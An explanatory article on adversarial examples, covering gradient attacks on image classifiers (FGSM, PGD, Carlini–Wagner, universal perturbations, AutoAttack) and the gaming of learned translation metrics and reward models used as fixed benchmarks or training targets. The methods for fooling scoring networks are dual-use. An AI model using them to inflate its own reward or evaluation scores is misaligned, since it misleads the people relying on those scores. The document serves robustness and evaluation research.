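# Adversarial Examples and the Reliability of Learned Text Metrics as Fixed Benchmarks

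## Image classifiers, learned text metrics and fixed benchmarks

An adversarial example is an input chosen to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output, but which would not mislead a competent human judge. The best-known cases come from image classification, where a change to the pixels too small for a person to notice can switch a program's answer from the right object to a wrong one. A learned text metric is a neural network that scores the quality of a translation, a summary or a chatbot's answer. Research groups often use the same unchanged metric for years to compare competing systems. If learned metrics share the weakness of image classifiers, a system can rise in the rankings even if its output has not improved.

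### Networks, parameters and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is a very large set of adjustable constants, called parameters or weights. For an image classifier, x is a list of pixel brightnesses and the output is a list of class scores, one for each kind of object the classifier can name, such as 4.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and −2.0 for "bus". The classifier's answer is the class with the highest score, which here is "cat" by a margin of 0.3.

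Training sets the network's parameters by running it on examples with known answers, measuring the error with a formula called the loss, and shifting every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. That direction comes from the gradient, the list of a function's partial derivatives, which measure how much the output changes per unit of change in each variable when the others are held fixed. For a short step of a given length, moving along the gradient raises the function fastest, and moving in the opposite direction lowers it fastest. For example, the function s = 3a − b has the gradient (3, −1), so the quickest way to raise s is to increase a by three units for every unit you decrease b.

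The same calculus works on the input. If θ is fixed and the pixels are the variables, the gradient of the "dog" score minus the "cat" score shows how to adjust each pixel to close that margin of 0.3 efficiently. Computing this gradient exactly requires the parameters, because the function depends on all of them. Someone who has the parameters and everything else about the model has white-box access, while someone who can only submit inputs and see outputs has query access.

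Networks that score text differ from image classifiers mainly in their input and output. Software splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the network turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Later layers adjust each embedding to fit the surrounding words. The output is usually one number, the quality score.

### Scoring a translation

*BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) uses three English sentences to show where counting words goes wrong. They could be translations of the French sentence *Les gens aiment les voitures étrangères*. The human reference translation is *people like foreign cars*. One system produces *people like visiting places abroad*, which is wrong, and another produces *consumers prefer imported cars*, which is roughly right.

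As Papineni (2002) explains in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, BLEU finds the fraction of the candidate's n-grams (runs of n consecutive words, typically for n from one to four) that also occur in the reference. It averages these fractions over n and multiplies the result by a penalty if the candidate is too short. The holiday sentence shares two of its five words and one of its four word pairs with the reference. The car sentence shares one of its four words and no pairs, so the smoothed variant of BLEU used for single sentences ranks the mistranslation higher. (Plain BLEU would score both zero, because neither shares a run of three words with the reference.) Concern about gaming is as old as automatic metrics. Papineni likens the length penalty to a "cheating detector", since without it a system could score well by outputting only its few highest-confidence words.

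BERTScore, the metric that Zhang and colleagues propose, compares embeddings where BLEU compares spellings. The embeddings come from BERT, a network that learned to fill in missing words in large amounts of text. Let x₁, x₂, … be the vectors of the reference tokens and x̂₁, x̂₂, … those of the candidate tokens, all scaled to length one, so that the product xᵢ·x̂ⱼ is the cosine of the angle between two of them. Each reference token keeps its best match in the candidate, and the average of these matches is the recall:

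R = (1/|x|) Σᵢ maxⱼ xᵢ·x̂ⱼ

Here |x| is the number of reference tokens. Swapping the two sentences gives the precision P, and the final score is F = 2PR/(P + R). *Imported* can now count as a near match for *foreign*, and *consumers* for *people*. The formula uses no human ratings. Zhang and colleagues point out that it is also differentiable, so a developer can use it directly to train a translation system.

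BLEURT, COMET and MetricX learn the score itself from human ratings. Sellam and Das (2020), in *BLEURT*, start from BERT, train it further on synthetic data and then fit it to human judgements of translations. *Learning to Evaluate Translation Beyond English* (2020) gives the formulas. BERT turns the reference and the candidate together into one vector v, and the predicted score is ŷ = Wv + b, where W and b are additional parameters. Training minimises (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)², the average squared difference between human ratings yᵢ and predictions over N rated examples. For the sentences about cars, BLEURT has the same inputs as BERTScore, but no rule specifies which words to compare. Any pattern that correlated with high ratings in the training data can affect the score, even if it has nothing to do with translation.

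COMET takes the French source sentence as well as the reference and the candidate. A related metric, CometKiwi, drops the reference and compares the candidate directly with the French, which is called quality estimation. MetricX-25, which Juraska, Domhan and colleagues (2025) describe in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval*, works with or without a reference. Its designers trained it on overall scores from 0 to 100, mostly given by non-experts, and on penalty points for errors marked by professional translators, generally one point for a minor error and five for a major one. They also added some artificial bad translations, including fluent sentences unrelated to the source, because the ordinary rating data contain too few such examples for the network to learn from.

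Scoring against a reference also has a drawback, because the reference may be poor. *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared language pairs with strong and weak references. For BLEU, BERTScore and three similar metrics, agreement with human judges was about 0.15 lower in the pairs with weak references, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Several metrics that use no reference did better on those pairs.

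The newest family of metrics, LLM judges, needs no special training. An LLM judge is a general-purpose large language model instructed to score a text or choose the better of two. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) prompt OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a commercial model whose weights they do not have, to rate each passage of a translation without listing the errors or justifying the score. Open models can also be good judges. In *CompactQE*, Guttmann, Fraś and colleagues use ones with fewer than 30 billion parameters and get better agreement with humans, at the level of whole systems, than traditional neural metrics give.

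| Metric | Inputs besides the candidate | Underlying network | Fitted to human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | reference | none | no |
| BERTScore | reference | BERT or a relative | no |
| BLEURT | reference | BERT | yes |
| COMET-22 | source and reference | XLM-RoBERTa | yes |
| CometKiwi-22 | source | InfoXLM | yes |
| MetricX-25 | source, reference optional | Gemma 3 12B | yes |
| Pterodactyl | source | GPT-5.4 | no, but rated data guided the choice of prompt |

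### How researchers validate a metric

Researchers trust a metric when its scores agree with human judgments. The main test of translation metrics takes place at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. Every year its organisers collect the outputs of many systems, have annotators rate them, and check each metric against the ratings. Segment-level agreement measures whether the metric gives the better of two translations of a passage a higher score. System-level agreement measures how well the metric compares whole systems, which determines whether a leaderboard is useful. Older studies report a correlation coefficient. At WMT25 the system-level measure was a refined form of pairwise accuracy, the share of system pairs that the metric and humans put in the same order, on which guessing would score about 0.5.

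In the WMT25 results of Lavie and colleagues, which cover fourteen language pairs, GPT-4.1 as a judge scored 0.849 at the system level and COMET-22 scored 0.709. As a check, the organisers also entered two deliberately limited metrics. One predicts a translation's quality from the source text alone, and it scored 0.509, as expected. The other receives only the translation, so it cannot check the meaning against the source, yet it scored 0.572, ahead of the widely used CometKiwi at 0.526. *Quantize, Qualify, Rerank* (2026), a study of compressed translation models, states that no translation metric is uniformly reliable, particularly for comparing close systems.

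A metric can correlate highly with human scores across many systems and still usually fail to identify the best one. Zhang and colleagues randomly mixed the outputs of real Czech-to-English translation systems to make 10,000 hybrid systems. Across these, BLEU correlated with human scores at 0.956 and BERTScore at 0.978. They then repeatedly drew 100 hybrids and checked whether the one with the highest metric score was also the one humans rated highest. It was in 13 per cent of draws for BLEU and 17.5 per cent for BERTScore. Random choice would succeed in 1 per cent, so both metrics did better than chance, but they were much better at separating good systems from bad ones than at finding the best.

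When someone picks an output because of its high score, the score tends to overstate the output's quality. Suppose the score is m = q + e, where q is true quality and e is error, and that over ordinary outputs q and e are independent and normally distributed around zero. If ρ is the correlation between score and quality, an output with score m has an expected quality of ρ²m. Even if ρ is 0.8, when a developer generates many translations and keeps one that scores ten points above average, only 6.4 of those points are expected to be quality, and the other 3.6 are expected to be error.

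This is the mild case, because the candidates still come from the ordinary population on which the validators measured ρ. Training a system on the score, or following a gradient, can lead to kinds of text that no annotator rated, for which the measured ρ does not limit e. In *BLEURT Has Universal Translations*, Yan, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a system against BLEURT until it produced high-scoring text that was not a translation of the source. Milder optimisation also affects the validation figures. When Lavie and colleagues excluded systems that might have been tuned on automatic metrics, COMET-22's agreement with humans rose from 0.709 to 0.770.

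### What freezing a metric buys

A fixed benchmark is a test whose data and scoring function stay the same, so that scores from different times can be compared. Fixed benchmarks are attractive partly because they save money. Papineni notes that reference translations are a one-time expense shared by all later evaluations, and that scoring another system then costs almost nothing. Human judges have to evaluate every new system from scratch, and Juraska and colleagues consider regular human evaluation infeasible now that strong new models appear monthly.

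The other attraction of a fixed metric is a stable unit of measurement. Lavie and colleagues calculate that a gap of 3.0 points on BLEU, or 0.017 on COMET-22, gives 80 per cent confidence that human raters would find a significant difference between two systems. Such conversions hold only for one exact version of a metric. MetricX's developers replaced its underlying network and removed the ceiling of 25 on its penalty score between the 2024 and 2025 versions, so scores from the two are not directly comparable.

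A flaw in a frozen metric remains until someone retires the metric. Meanwhile, everyone who competes on the benchmark can keep probing for the flaw, or come to exploit it unintentionally by keeping whichever version of their system scores best. Translation systems also change while the metric does not, so it ends up scoring kinds of output that were rare or absent in its training data. WMT avoids some of these problems by starting again each year with new human ratings. WMT (2026) also includes a "breaking round", in which participants construct examples that current metrics fail to score correctly. Renewing the evaluation keeps it reliable, but gives up the long, unbroken series of scores that a fixed benchmark is meant to provide.

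Freezing a metric is a separate decision from publishing it. An organisation can keep the same weights on a private server for ten years, or publish the weights of a metric it replaces every year.

### Reward models do the same job

Developers of large language models also use scoring networks during training. In reinforcement learning, the language model produces answers, a reward model scores them, and training adjusts the language model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. In *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat*, Gehrmann (2025) argues that reward models and evaluation metrics are the same kind of object because each takes a generated text and returns a number that should track human judgement. BLEURT was introduced as a metric and tested by WMT before other researchers tried it as a reward.

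Metrics tend to measure one narrow quality, whereas a reward model must handle many tasks and also judge matters such as whether a chatbot rightly refused a request. But the two overlap enough to be compared directly. On a hard test of picking the better of two English-to-Chinese translations, Gehrmann found that CometKiwi, a three-year-old metric with 550 million parameters, was right 86 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 80 per cent. For Chinese-to-English translations, GPT-4o did better, by 77 per cent to 59. Researchers in the two fields still seldom cite each other.

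Reward models are similar to learned metrics and are used as optimization targets, so they help show how a learned metric behaves when a system is optimized against it. Gehrmann nevertheless warns against using the same model for both purposes, citing Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. A score that has guided training can no longer serve as independent evidence that the training worked.

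### Two claims about public parameters

Gaming a benchmark means raising the score, intentionally or not, without raising the quality that the score is meant to measure. Two claims about gaming are easy to confuse because both contain the words "requires public parameters".

One view is that people can game a metric only if its parameters are public, because they need the weights to compute the gradient. An organisation could therefore protect its benchmark by keeping the weights private. The other view is that a metric becomes hard to game only if its parameters are public, because outsiders can find and repair weaknesses only in a model they can inspect. Keeping the weights private would then leave the benchmark fragile.

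The two claims recommend opposite policies, but both could be false, because the gaming claim is about what an attacker needs and the resistance claim is about what a defender needs. If someone games a metric through query access alone, the gaming claim is false, but that doesn't show that publishing the weights would have made the metric stronger. The resistance claim would be refuted only by a metric that its owner hardened in private and that then withstood capable attackers.

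## How a small perturbation changes a classifier's prediction

Classic attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which fits the view that an attacker needs the model's parameters. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2025) gives a typical example. The classifier VGG-19 labels a photograph "robin" with 98.23 per cent confidence. After each pixel is changed by at most 4 of the 255 brightness steps, the photograph looks the same to a person, but VGG-19 puts it in a different category.

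### The formal definition

Write x for an image as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, y for its true class, and f(x)_c for the classifier's score for class c. A perturbation δ is a list of changes, one for each number in x. The changed image x + δ is an adversarial example if its numbers still lie between 0 and 1 and

arg max_c f(x + δ)_c ≠ y  and  ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The expression arg max_c means "the class c with the highest score", so the first condition requires the classifier to give a wrong answer. The second limits the size of the change, ‖δ‖, to the perturbation budget ε. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong class, while a targeted attack requires a particular one, such as "dog" for a picture of a cat.

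Because the formula does not include a human judgment of the perturbed image, researchers choose a budget so small that every image within it should keep its true label, as Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench*. The definition stops making sense if the budget is too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker who can change each pixel by more than half its range can turn any image uniformly grey, and no classifier could then label it correctly.

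Ordinary errors satisfy the formula too, because δ may be zero. Carlini and Wagner (2016) note in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that if a classifier labels 80 per cent of images correctly, an attacker doesn't need to change the other 20 per cent. The surprising cases are the images that the classifier labels correctly until someone changes them slightly.

Distribution shift is a separate problem in which the images a classifier receives in use differ from its training images, for example because of fog, blur or another camera. Nobody chooses these changes to cause errors, and they are often easy to see. Croce and colleagues measure their effect by averaging accuracy over many kinds and strengths of corruption, whereas an adversarial test looks for the worst change within the perturbation budget. Random noise also tests the average case, even when it is the same size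 as an adversarial perturbation.

Classifiers can also give confident answers about images that show nothing. In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) start from random noise and follow the gradient until a network assigns a probability above 90 per cent to "cat", though a person still sees only noise. Such an image is an adversarial example in the broad sense of an input chosen to produce a wrong output, but the formula does not cover it because it is not a slightly altered picture of something else. Training against BLEURT produced high-scoring texts that were not translations, and these are more like this noise than like the robin.

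### Norms and budgets

Researchers mostly measure δ in one of two ways. The L∞ norm ("L-infinity") is the largest change to any single number in the image, and the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance:

‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|  and  ‖δ‖₂ = √(Σᵢ δᵢ²).

An L∞ bound lets the attacker change every pixel, but each one only slightly. An L2 bound limits the overall size of the perturbation, so the attacker can make small changes to many pixels or larger changes to a few. Some attacks instead use L0, which counts the changed pixels regardless of how much each one changed.

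Much of the research uses the same datasets and budgets. CIFAR-10 consists of colour images in ten classes. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 3,072 numbers per image. The usual budget is 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2. For ImageNet, a collection of larger photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual L∞ budget is 4/255. The denominator is 255 because computers store brightness as a whole number from 0 to 255. With a budget of 8/255, the attacker can raise or lower each number by up to eight steps, or about 3 per cent of the range.

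The two CIFAR-10 budgets allow different changes. An attacker who uses the whole L∞ budget on every number moves the image by an L2 distance of (8/255) × √3,072 ≈ 1.74, over three times the L2 budget of 0.5. Spread evenly, the L2 budget allows a change of only about 2.3 brightness steps per number. But it also lets an attacker change a single number by half its range, which the L∞ budget does not allow.

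No norm matches human vision well. Shifting a detailed photograph sideways by one pixel changes many of its pixel values a great deal, but a viewer will hardly notice. Carlini and Wagner accept the norms as imperfect stand-ins for what people perceive. Croce and colleagues call resistance to small perturbations a necessary but not sufficient kind of robustness.

### The first experiments

The term "adversarial examples" for such images comes from Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image x and a wrong class t, and searched for the smallest change that would make a network answer t. They could not solve this problem exactly, so they minimised

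c‖δ‖ + loss(x + δ, t)

with a standard optimisation algorithm called L-BFGS, while keeping every pixel in its valid range. The loss is low when the network gives class t a high probability. The constant c sets how heavily the size of the change counts, and they searched over its values for a small change that worked.

"Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports that its method for altering images succeeded on every image tested, with several networks, and that the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. For AlexNet, a leading ImageNet classifier of the time, the average distortion across 64 cases was 0.0065, which is less than two brightness steps. The paper includes a random selection of these images, all of which AlexNet labelled "ostrich".

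They compared adversarial changes with random noise on MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 pixel images of handwritten digits. One small network misclassified 1.64 per cent of the test digits. Adversarial changes with an average size of 0.058 per pixel reduced its accuracy on the training digits to zero, yet random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors. With noise of size 1, which made the digits hardly readable, 51 per cent were still classified correctly. Accuracy on noisy images is therefore poor evidence that a network will withstand changes chosen to fool it.

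### A linear example

A very simple classifier is enough to show how the choice of a change can matter more than its size. Suppose that the classifier computes

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

and answers "dog" if s is positive and "cat" if s is negative. The image has n = 3,072 numbers, and the weights wᵢ have an average absolute value of 0.01. A perturbation changes s by Σ wᵢδᵢ. To raise s as far as possible, an attacker with an L∞ budget should increase xᵢ by ε wherever wᵢ is positive and decrease it by ε wherever wᵢ is negative. Every term then adds ε|wᵢ| to the score, for a total of

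ε Σ|wᵢ| = (8/255) × 0.01 × 3,072 ≈ 0.96.

If the attacker instead tosses a coin to decide each sign, most of the contributions cancel. The change in s is zero on average, with a standard deviation of ε√(Σ wᵢ²). When all the weights have the same absolute value, this equals

(8/255) × 0.01 × √3,072 ≈ 0.017.

The chosen signs are thus √3,072, or about 55, times as effective as a typical set of random ones, although every pixel moves by the same amount in both cases. (If the weights follow a bell curve around zero, the ratio is about 44.)

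In the earlier picture, "cat" led "dog" by 0.3, so s, the dog score minus the cat score, starts at −0.3. An attacker who knows the signs of the weights can close this gap by changing each number by about 2.5 brightness steps. Random changes of the full eight steps would close it only if their effect were 17 standard deviations from the average, which in practice never happens.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this argument, emphasising that the limit on each pixel stays fixed as images get larger, while the possible change in the score grows with the number of pixels. The paper also tested the argument on a linear classifier that separated handwritten threes from sevens in the MNIST dataset. The classifier's error rate was 1.6 per cent on ordinary digits and 99 per cent on digits perturbed with ε = 0.25. That perturbation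 is large, but people can still read the perturbed digits easily because MNIST digits are nearly pure black and white.

Although a deep network is nonlinear, its gradient near any one image can be used in place of the weights to solve the same problem approximately. The approximation can be poor, since *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks are less linear along the attack direction than along random ones.

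### The fast gradient sign method

Goodfellow and colleagues used the linear argument to design an attack on deep networks called the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The attacker keeps the parameters θ fixed and changes the image x to raise the loss L(θ, x, y).

The attacker first runs the image through the network and computes the loss for the true class y. A backward pass through the layers then gives the partial derivative of the loss with respect to each number in the image. Finally, the attacker moves each number by ε in the direction of its derivative's sign:

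x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y)).

For example, if the derivatives for the first three pixels are 0.2, −0.003 and 0.05 and the budget is 0.03, those pixels change by +0.03, −0.03 and +0.03. The pixel with the tiny derivative of −0.003 still moves by the full amount because an L∞ budget limits each pixel separately. Any pixel value that ends up below 0 or above 1 is set to the nearest valid value.

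The attack takes one forward and one backward pass, about as much computation as a single training step on that image. With ε = 0.25 on MNIST, it made a deep network misclassify 89.4 per cent of the digits, with an average confidence of 97.6 per cent. On CIFAR-10, with rescaled pixels and ε = 0.1, the error rate was 87.15 per cent. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network only on ordinary digits, and the attack with ε = 0.3 reduced its accuracy from 99.2 per cent to 6.4 per cent. Goodfellow and colleagues show a photograph that the ImageNet classifier GoogLeNet labels differently after a perturbation no larger than the smallest brightness step that an image file can store.

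### Projected gradient descent

FGSM computes the gradient only once, at the original image. In a deep network the gradient changes along the way, so a direction that is good at the start may be bad by the end. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and computes a new gradient after each:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y))).

The attack usually starts at a random point x⁰ within the budget, and α is the size of a step. The symbol Π stands for projection, which moves any point outside the budget to the nearest point inside it. Suppose that a pixel has an original brightness of 100 and the budget is eight steps, so it must stay between 92 and 108. If it has reached 107 and the next step would take it to 109, projection sets it to 108. (The word "descent" is a convention. The attack climbs the loss, which is the same as descending its negative.)

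For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues set the budget to eight brightness steps and α to two. They attacked a network they had trained to resist such perturbations, which classified 87.3 per cent of ordinary images correctly. FGSM reduced its accuracy to 56.1 per cent, seven rounds of PGD to 50.0 per cent and 20 rounds to 45.8 per cent. The network and budget were the same each time, so the differences between these three results came from the attack.

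Gradient methods can get stuck at a local maximum, a point where every small move lowers the loss even though the loss is higher elsewhere. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues took five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each. The runs ended at many different perturbations with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attacker who relies on gradients alone would do much better than PGD. Their experiment supports the conjecture for the networks they tested, but a defence can also make the gradient uninformative.

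### The Carlini–Wagner attack

FGSM and PGD raise the loss as far as they can within a fixed budget. Carlini and Wagner return to the problem of Szegedy and colleagues, finding the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong class t. In the L2 version of their attack they minimise

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ),

g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Z(x′)ᵢ − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ ).

Z(x′)ᵢ is the raw score of class i, before the network converts its scores into probabilities, and g measures how far the target class's score is below the highest other score. In the cat picture the scores were 4.1 for "cat", 3.8 for "dog" and −2.0 for "bus", so if the target is "dog", g = 4.1 − 3.8 = 0.3. As the dog score rises to match the highest other score, g falls to zero. If κ = 0, g stops there, and the search can then improve only by making δ smaller. If κ = 5, g keeps falling as the dog score pulls ahead, until "dog" leads by 5, which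 produces a more confident mistake.

Two practical details make the search work:

- **Valid pixels.** The attacker writes each number of the new image as ½(tanh(vᵢ) + 1) and adjusts vᵢ. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, the pixel always lies between 0 and 1, and the search never has to cut a step short.
- **The constant c.** If c is too small, leaving the image alone gives the lowest total. If c is too large, the search rushes to the target class and makes an unnecessarily large change. Carlini and Wagner look for the smallest c that works. In their main comparison they tried 20 values by binary search, with 10,000 gradient steps for each.

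At the end they round every pixel to a whole brightness step, then check that the classifier still mislabels the image, because rounding can undo a very small perturbation.

The function g was one of seven candidates. Cross-entropy, the loss that earlier attacks had generally used, was the worst of them and needed changes about three times as large as the best. The new attacks could make an ImageNet classifier give a wrong label by changing only the lowest-order bit of each pixel's brightness.

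Carlini and Wagner used the new attacks to test defensive distillation, a defence in which a second network learns from the probabilities a first one produces. Its inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of existing attacks from 95 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The new attacks succeeded on 100 per cent of images. Defensive distillation had made the adversarial examples harder for the older algorithms to find without removing them.

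### One perturbation for many images

All these attacks compute a new δ for each image. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (*Universal adversarial perturbations*, 2016) searched for a single perturbation v that changes a network's prediction on most images. They started with v = 0 and went through a set of training images one by one. If the network still gave x + v the same label as the image x, they computed the smallest extra change that would alter the label and added it to v. If v then exceeded the budget, they projected it back. They repeated this until v changed the labels of enough images.

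"Universal Adversarial Perturbations" used 10,000 ImageNet training images, ten per class on average, to compute a single perturbation that could be added to any image, and tested it on 50,000 others. The perturbation changed no pixel value by more than ten brightness steps (an L∞ limit). It changed the label of between 77.8 and 93.7 per cent of the new images, depending on which of six networks was attacked. A perturbation computed from only 500 training images, fewer than one per class, still changed more than 30 per cent of the labels that GoogLeNet assigned. These figures count all changed labels, including wrong labels that became right.

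Random noise again changed far fewer labels. Under an L2 budget on the CaffeNet network, the universal perturbation changed about 85 per cent of the labels, compared with 10 per cent for a random vector of the same length. The network assigned most of the altered images to a small number of labels.

Computing v this way requires white-box access, but someone with that access could compute v once and give it to people who have never seen the network, who would only have to add it to their images. Similarly, if a text scored well on a metric whatever the source sentence, anyone could copy it without access to the metric's parameters.

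### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. For N test images,

robust accuracy = (1/N) × (number of i with arg max_c f(xᵢ + δ)_c = yᵢ for all ‖δ‖ ≤ ε).

With ε = 0 this is ordinary accuracy, and a larger budget can only lower it.

Robust accuracy measured with a particular attack is an upper bound on the true value. One successful perturbation proves that an image is not robustly classified, but a better attack might succeed where one has failed. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly and an attack makes it mislabel 400 of those. Robust accuracy is then at most 50 per cent, and it could be far lower if the attack missed adversarial examples for the remaining 500.

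Nobody can check every perturbation. Even if an attacker on CIFAR-10 can change brightness only in whole steps, each of the 3,072 numbers in an image can take up to 17 values, which allows up to about 10^3,780 images. Croce and colleagues note that the exact calculation is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, so no known method does it efficiently in general.

Certification methods give a lower bound on robust accuracy by proving that no perturbation can change the label of particular images. The bound is often much too low to be useful. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) reports an unusually favourable case, an MNIST classifier trained for certification. Its proven robust accuracy was 93.32 per cent and its accuracy under the attacks was 93.96 per cent, so its true robust accuracy lies between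 the two.

### AutoAttack

Before 2020 most researchers tested their own defences with attacks they had set up themselves. Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning. The attacks run in sequence, each on the images the earlier ones failed to break, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

Two of the attacks are versions of PGD with an automatic step size. They begin with steps twice the size of the budget and check their progress at intervals. If fewer than three quarters of the recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, they halve the step size and restart from the best point so far.

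The two versions use different losses, because cross-entropy has a weakness. Take the picture with scores of 4.1, 3.8 and −2.0 and multiply every score by 1,000. The classifier's answers stay the same, but "cat" now leads by 300 instead of 0.3, and the computer rounds its probability to exactly 1. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, which leaves PGD with no direction to follow. Croce and Hein's alternative, the difference-of-logits ratio, divides one gap between scores by another:

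DLR = −(z_y − maxᵢ≠ᵧ zᵢ) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎).

Here z_y is the score of the true class, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the highest and third-highest scores. For the cat picture, DLR is −0.3/6.1 ≈ −0.05 with either set of scores, so multiplying the scores no longer hides the direction of attack. AutoAttack uses a variant of this loss to target nine wrong classes in turn.

One defended CIFAR-10 network in their tests shows the value of combining attacks. It classified 93.52 per cent of unperturbed images correctly, and its developers had reported a robust accuracy of 31.4 per cent.

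| Attack | Information used | Method | Accuracy left |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with automatic steps, cross-entropy | gradients | raises the ordinary loss within the budget | 89.48% |
| PGD with automatic steps, DLR | gradients | raises the rescaling-proof loss within the budget | 0.00% |
| FAB | gradients | looks for the smallest change that alters the label | 0.00% |
| Square Attack | class scores only | random search with up to 5,000 queries | 35.82% |

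Someone who ran only the first attack would have concluded that this network was one of the most robust in existence, although it had no measurable robustness. Square Attack, which uses no gradient, also did far better than the first attack.

Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 defended networks with no random component. In all but one case, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported. The difference was more than 10 percentage points for 13 of the networks and more than 30 for eight. In the remaining case, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 points higher, and the original evaluation had used a form of PGD that needs much more computation.

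AutoAttack also gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. For one CIFAR-10 defence with a published robust accuracy of 52.4 per cent, AutoAttack measured 18.50 per cent. Croce and colleagues then ran Square Attack from 30 random starting points instead of one, and accuracy fell to 7.40 per cent. Square Attack had already broken many images that survived the gradient attacks, despite using less information, which was a warning sign. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers the result by more than 0.2 points.

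RobustBench, the public leaderboard that Croce and colleagues run, ranks defended classifiers with AutoAttack and also shows the lowest accuracy that any other attack has produced. *VanillaBench* (2026) describes RobustBench as the most widely used standardised benchmark for adversarial robustness. The organisers exclude classifiers whose gradients are generally zero, whose answers vary at random, or which solve an optimisation problem for each image, because these features often defeat standard attacks without making a classifier much more robust. In 2026, Salvatore and colleagues tested a standard CIFAR-10 network with no defence. Its accuracy was 94.78 per cent on ordinary images and 0 per cent under AutoAttack with a budget of 8/255.

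### Vision-language models

CLIP, an influential vision-language model from 2021, converts an image into one vector and a piece of text into another. Its training makes the vectors of matching images and texts point in similar directions. To classify a picture, a user compares it with captions such as "a photo of a cat" and chooses the one with the highest cosine similarity. CLIP is in effect a learned score for how well a text fits an image, and it uses the same measure that BERTScore uses to compare words.

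According to Salvatore and colleagues, research had shown by 2021 that small perturbations can mislead CLIP. In experiments in March 2026, they tested how CLIP responds to meaningless images. They tested CLIP's two encoders in isolation, so their results do not measure how often a chatbot built on such an encoder would give a wrong answer.

Real photographs typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.3 with a short caption such as "an image of a cat", and white noise has about 0.25. Salvatore and colleagues started from random noise and followed the gradient until the cosine similarity was at least 0.6, twice the typical value for a real photograph. This worked as well for a caption of random letters as for "a photo of a bedroom".

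They also estimated how varied these high-scoring images are, using the participation ratio, roughly the number of independent directions in which a set of images differs. The ratio was about 20 for photographs of one kind of scene and above 135,000, out of a possible 150,528, for the images that CLIP matched to a caption. CLIP learned from image–caption pairs instead of a fixed list of classes, but it still had the weakness.

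## Why such perturbations exist

Gradient attacks find adversarial examples but don't explain why ordinary training leaves so many. Researchers have proposed several explanations but, as Salvatore and colleagues noted in 2026, have not agreed on one. The four proposed causes with substantial experimental support are that networks behave almost linearly, rely on patterns that people cannot see, assign an enormous range of images to each class, and store more features than a layer has dimensions. More than one explanation can be right, because a cause that is sufficient to produce adversarial examples in one network may be absent from another.

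### Linearity in many dimensions

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas earlier researchers had blamed extreme nonlinearity or overfitting. In a linear score, thousands of changes too small to notice can add up to a large change, as in the worked example with 3,072 pixel values. Deep networks are nonlinear overall, but their designers build them from nearly linear parts because such parts are easy to train with gradients. A ReLU, for instance, leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero.

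The success of the fast gradient sign method supports the linear explanation, since the method treats the network as linear. The same attack also defeats a purely linear classifier, so the vulnerability does not require depth. When Goodfellow and colleagues moved an image of a digit steadily along the attack direction, a deep network's class scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. Adversarial examples therefore fill broad regions, rather than the tiny isolated pockets expected if extreme nonlinearity caused them.

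Goodfellow and colleagues also tested a radial basis function (RBF) network, which is confident only near particular points it has learned. The attack raised its error rate to 55.4 per cent, but its average confidence when wrong was 1.2 per cent, compared with 60.6 per cent on ordinary digits. RBF networks generalise poorly, however, and the deeper versions that resisted attack were hard to train. They concluded that models that are easy to optimise are also easy to perturb.

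Linearity cannot be the whole explanation, though. In practice, projected gradient descent finds stronger L∞ attacks than one step of the fast gradient sign method, often by a lot. If the loss were exactly linear within the perturbation budget, that one step would already be the best attack. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) add in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust.

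Nearly linear parts also do not force a network to be vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues used adversarial training, which adds freshly perturbed images to the training data, on a network of the same type as their original one. Its error rate under the fast gradient sign method was 17.9 per cent, compared with 89.4 per cent for the original. The two networks had the same kinds of parts and differed only in their learned weights and number of units. So linearity explains how small changes add up, but not why ordinary training produces weights that respond to them.

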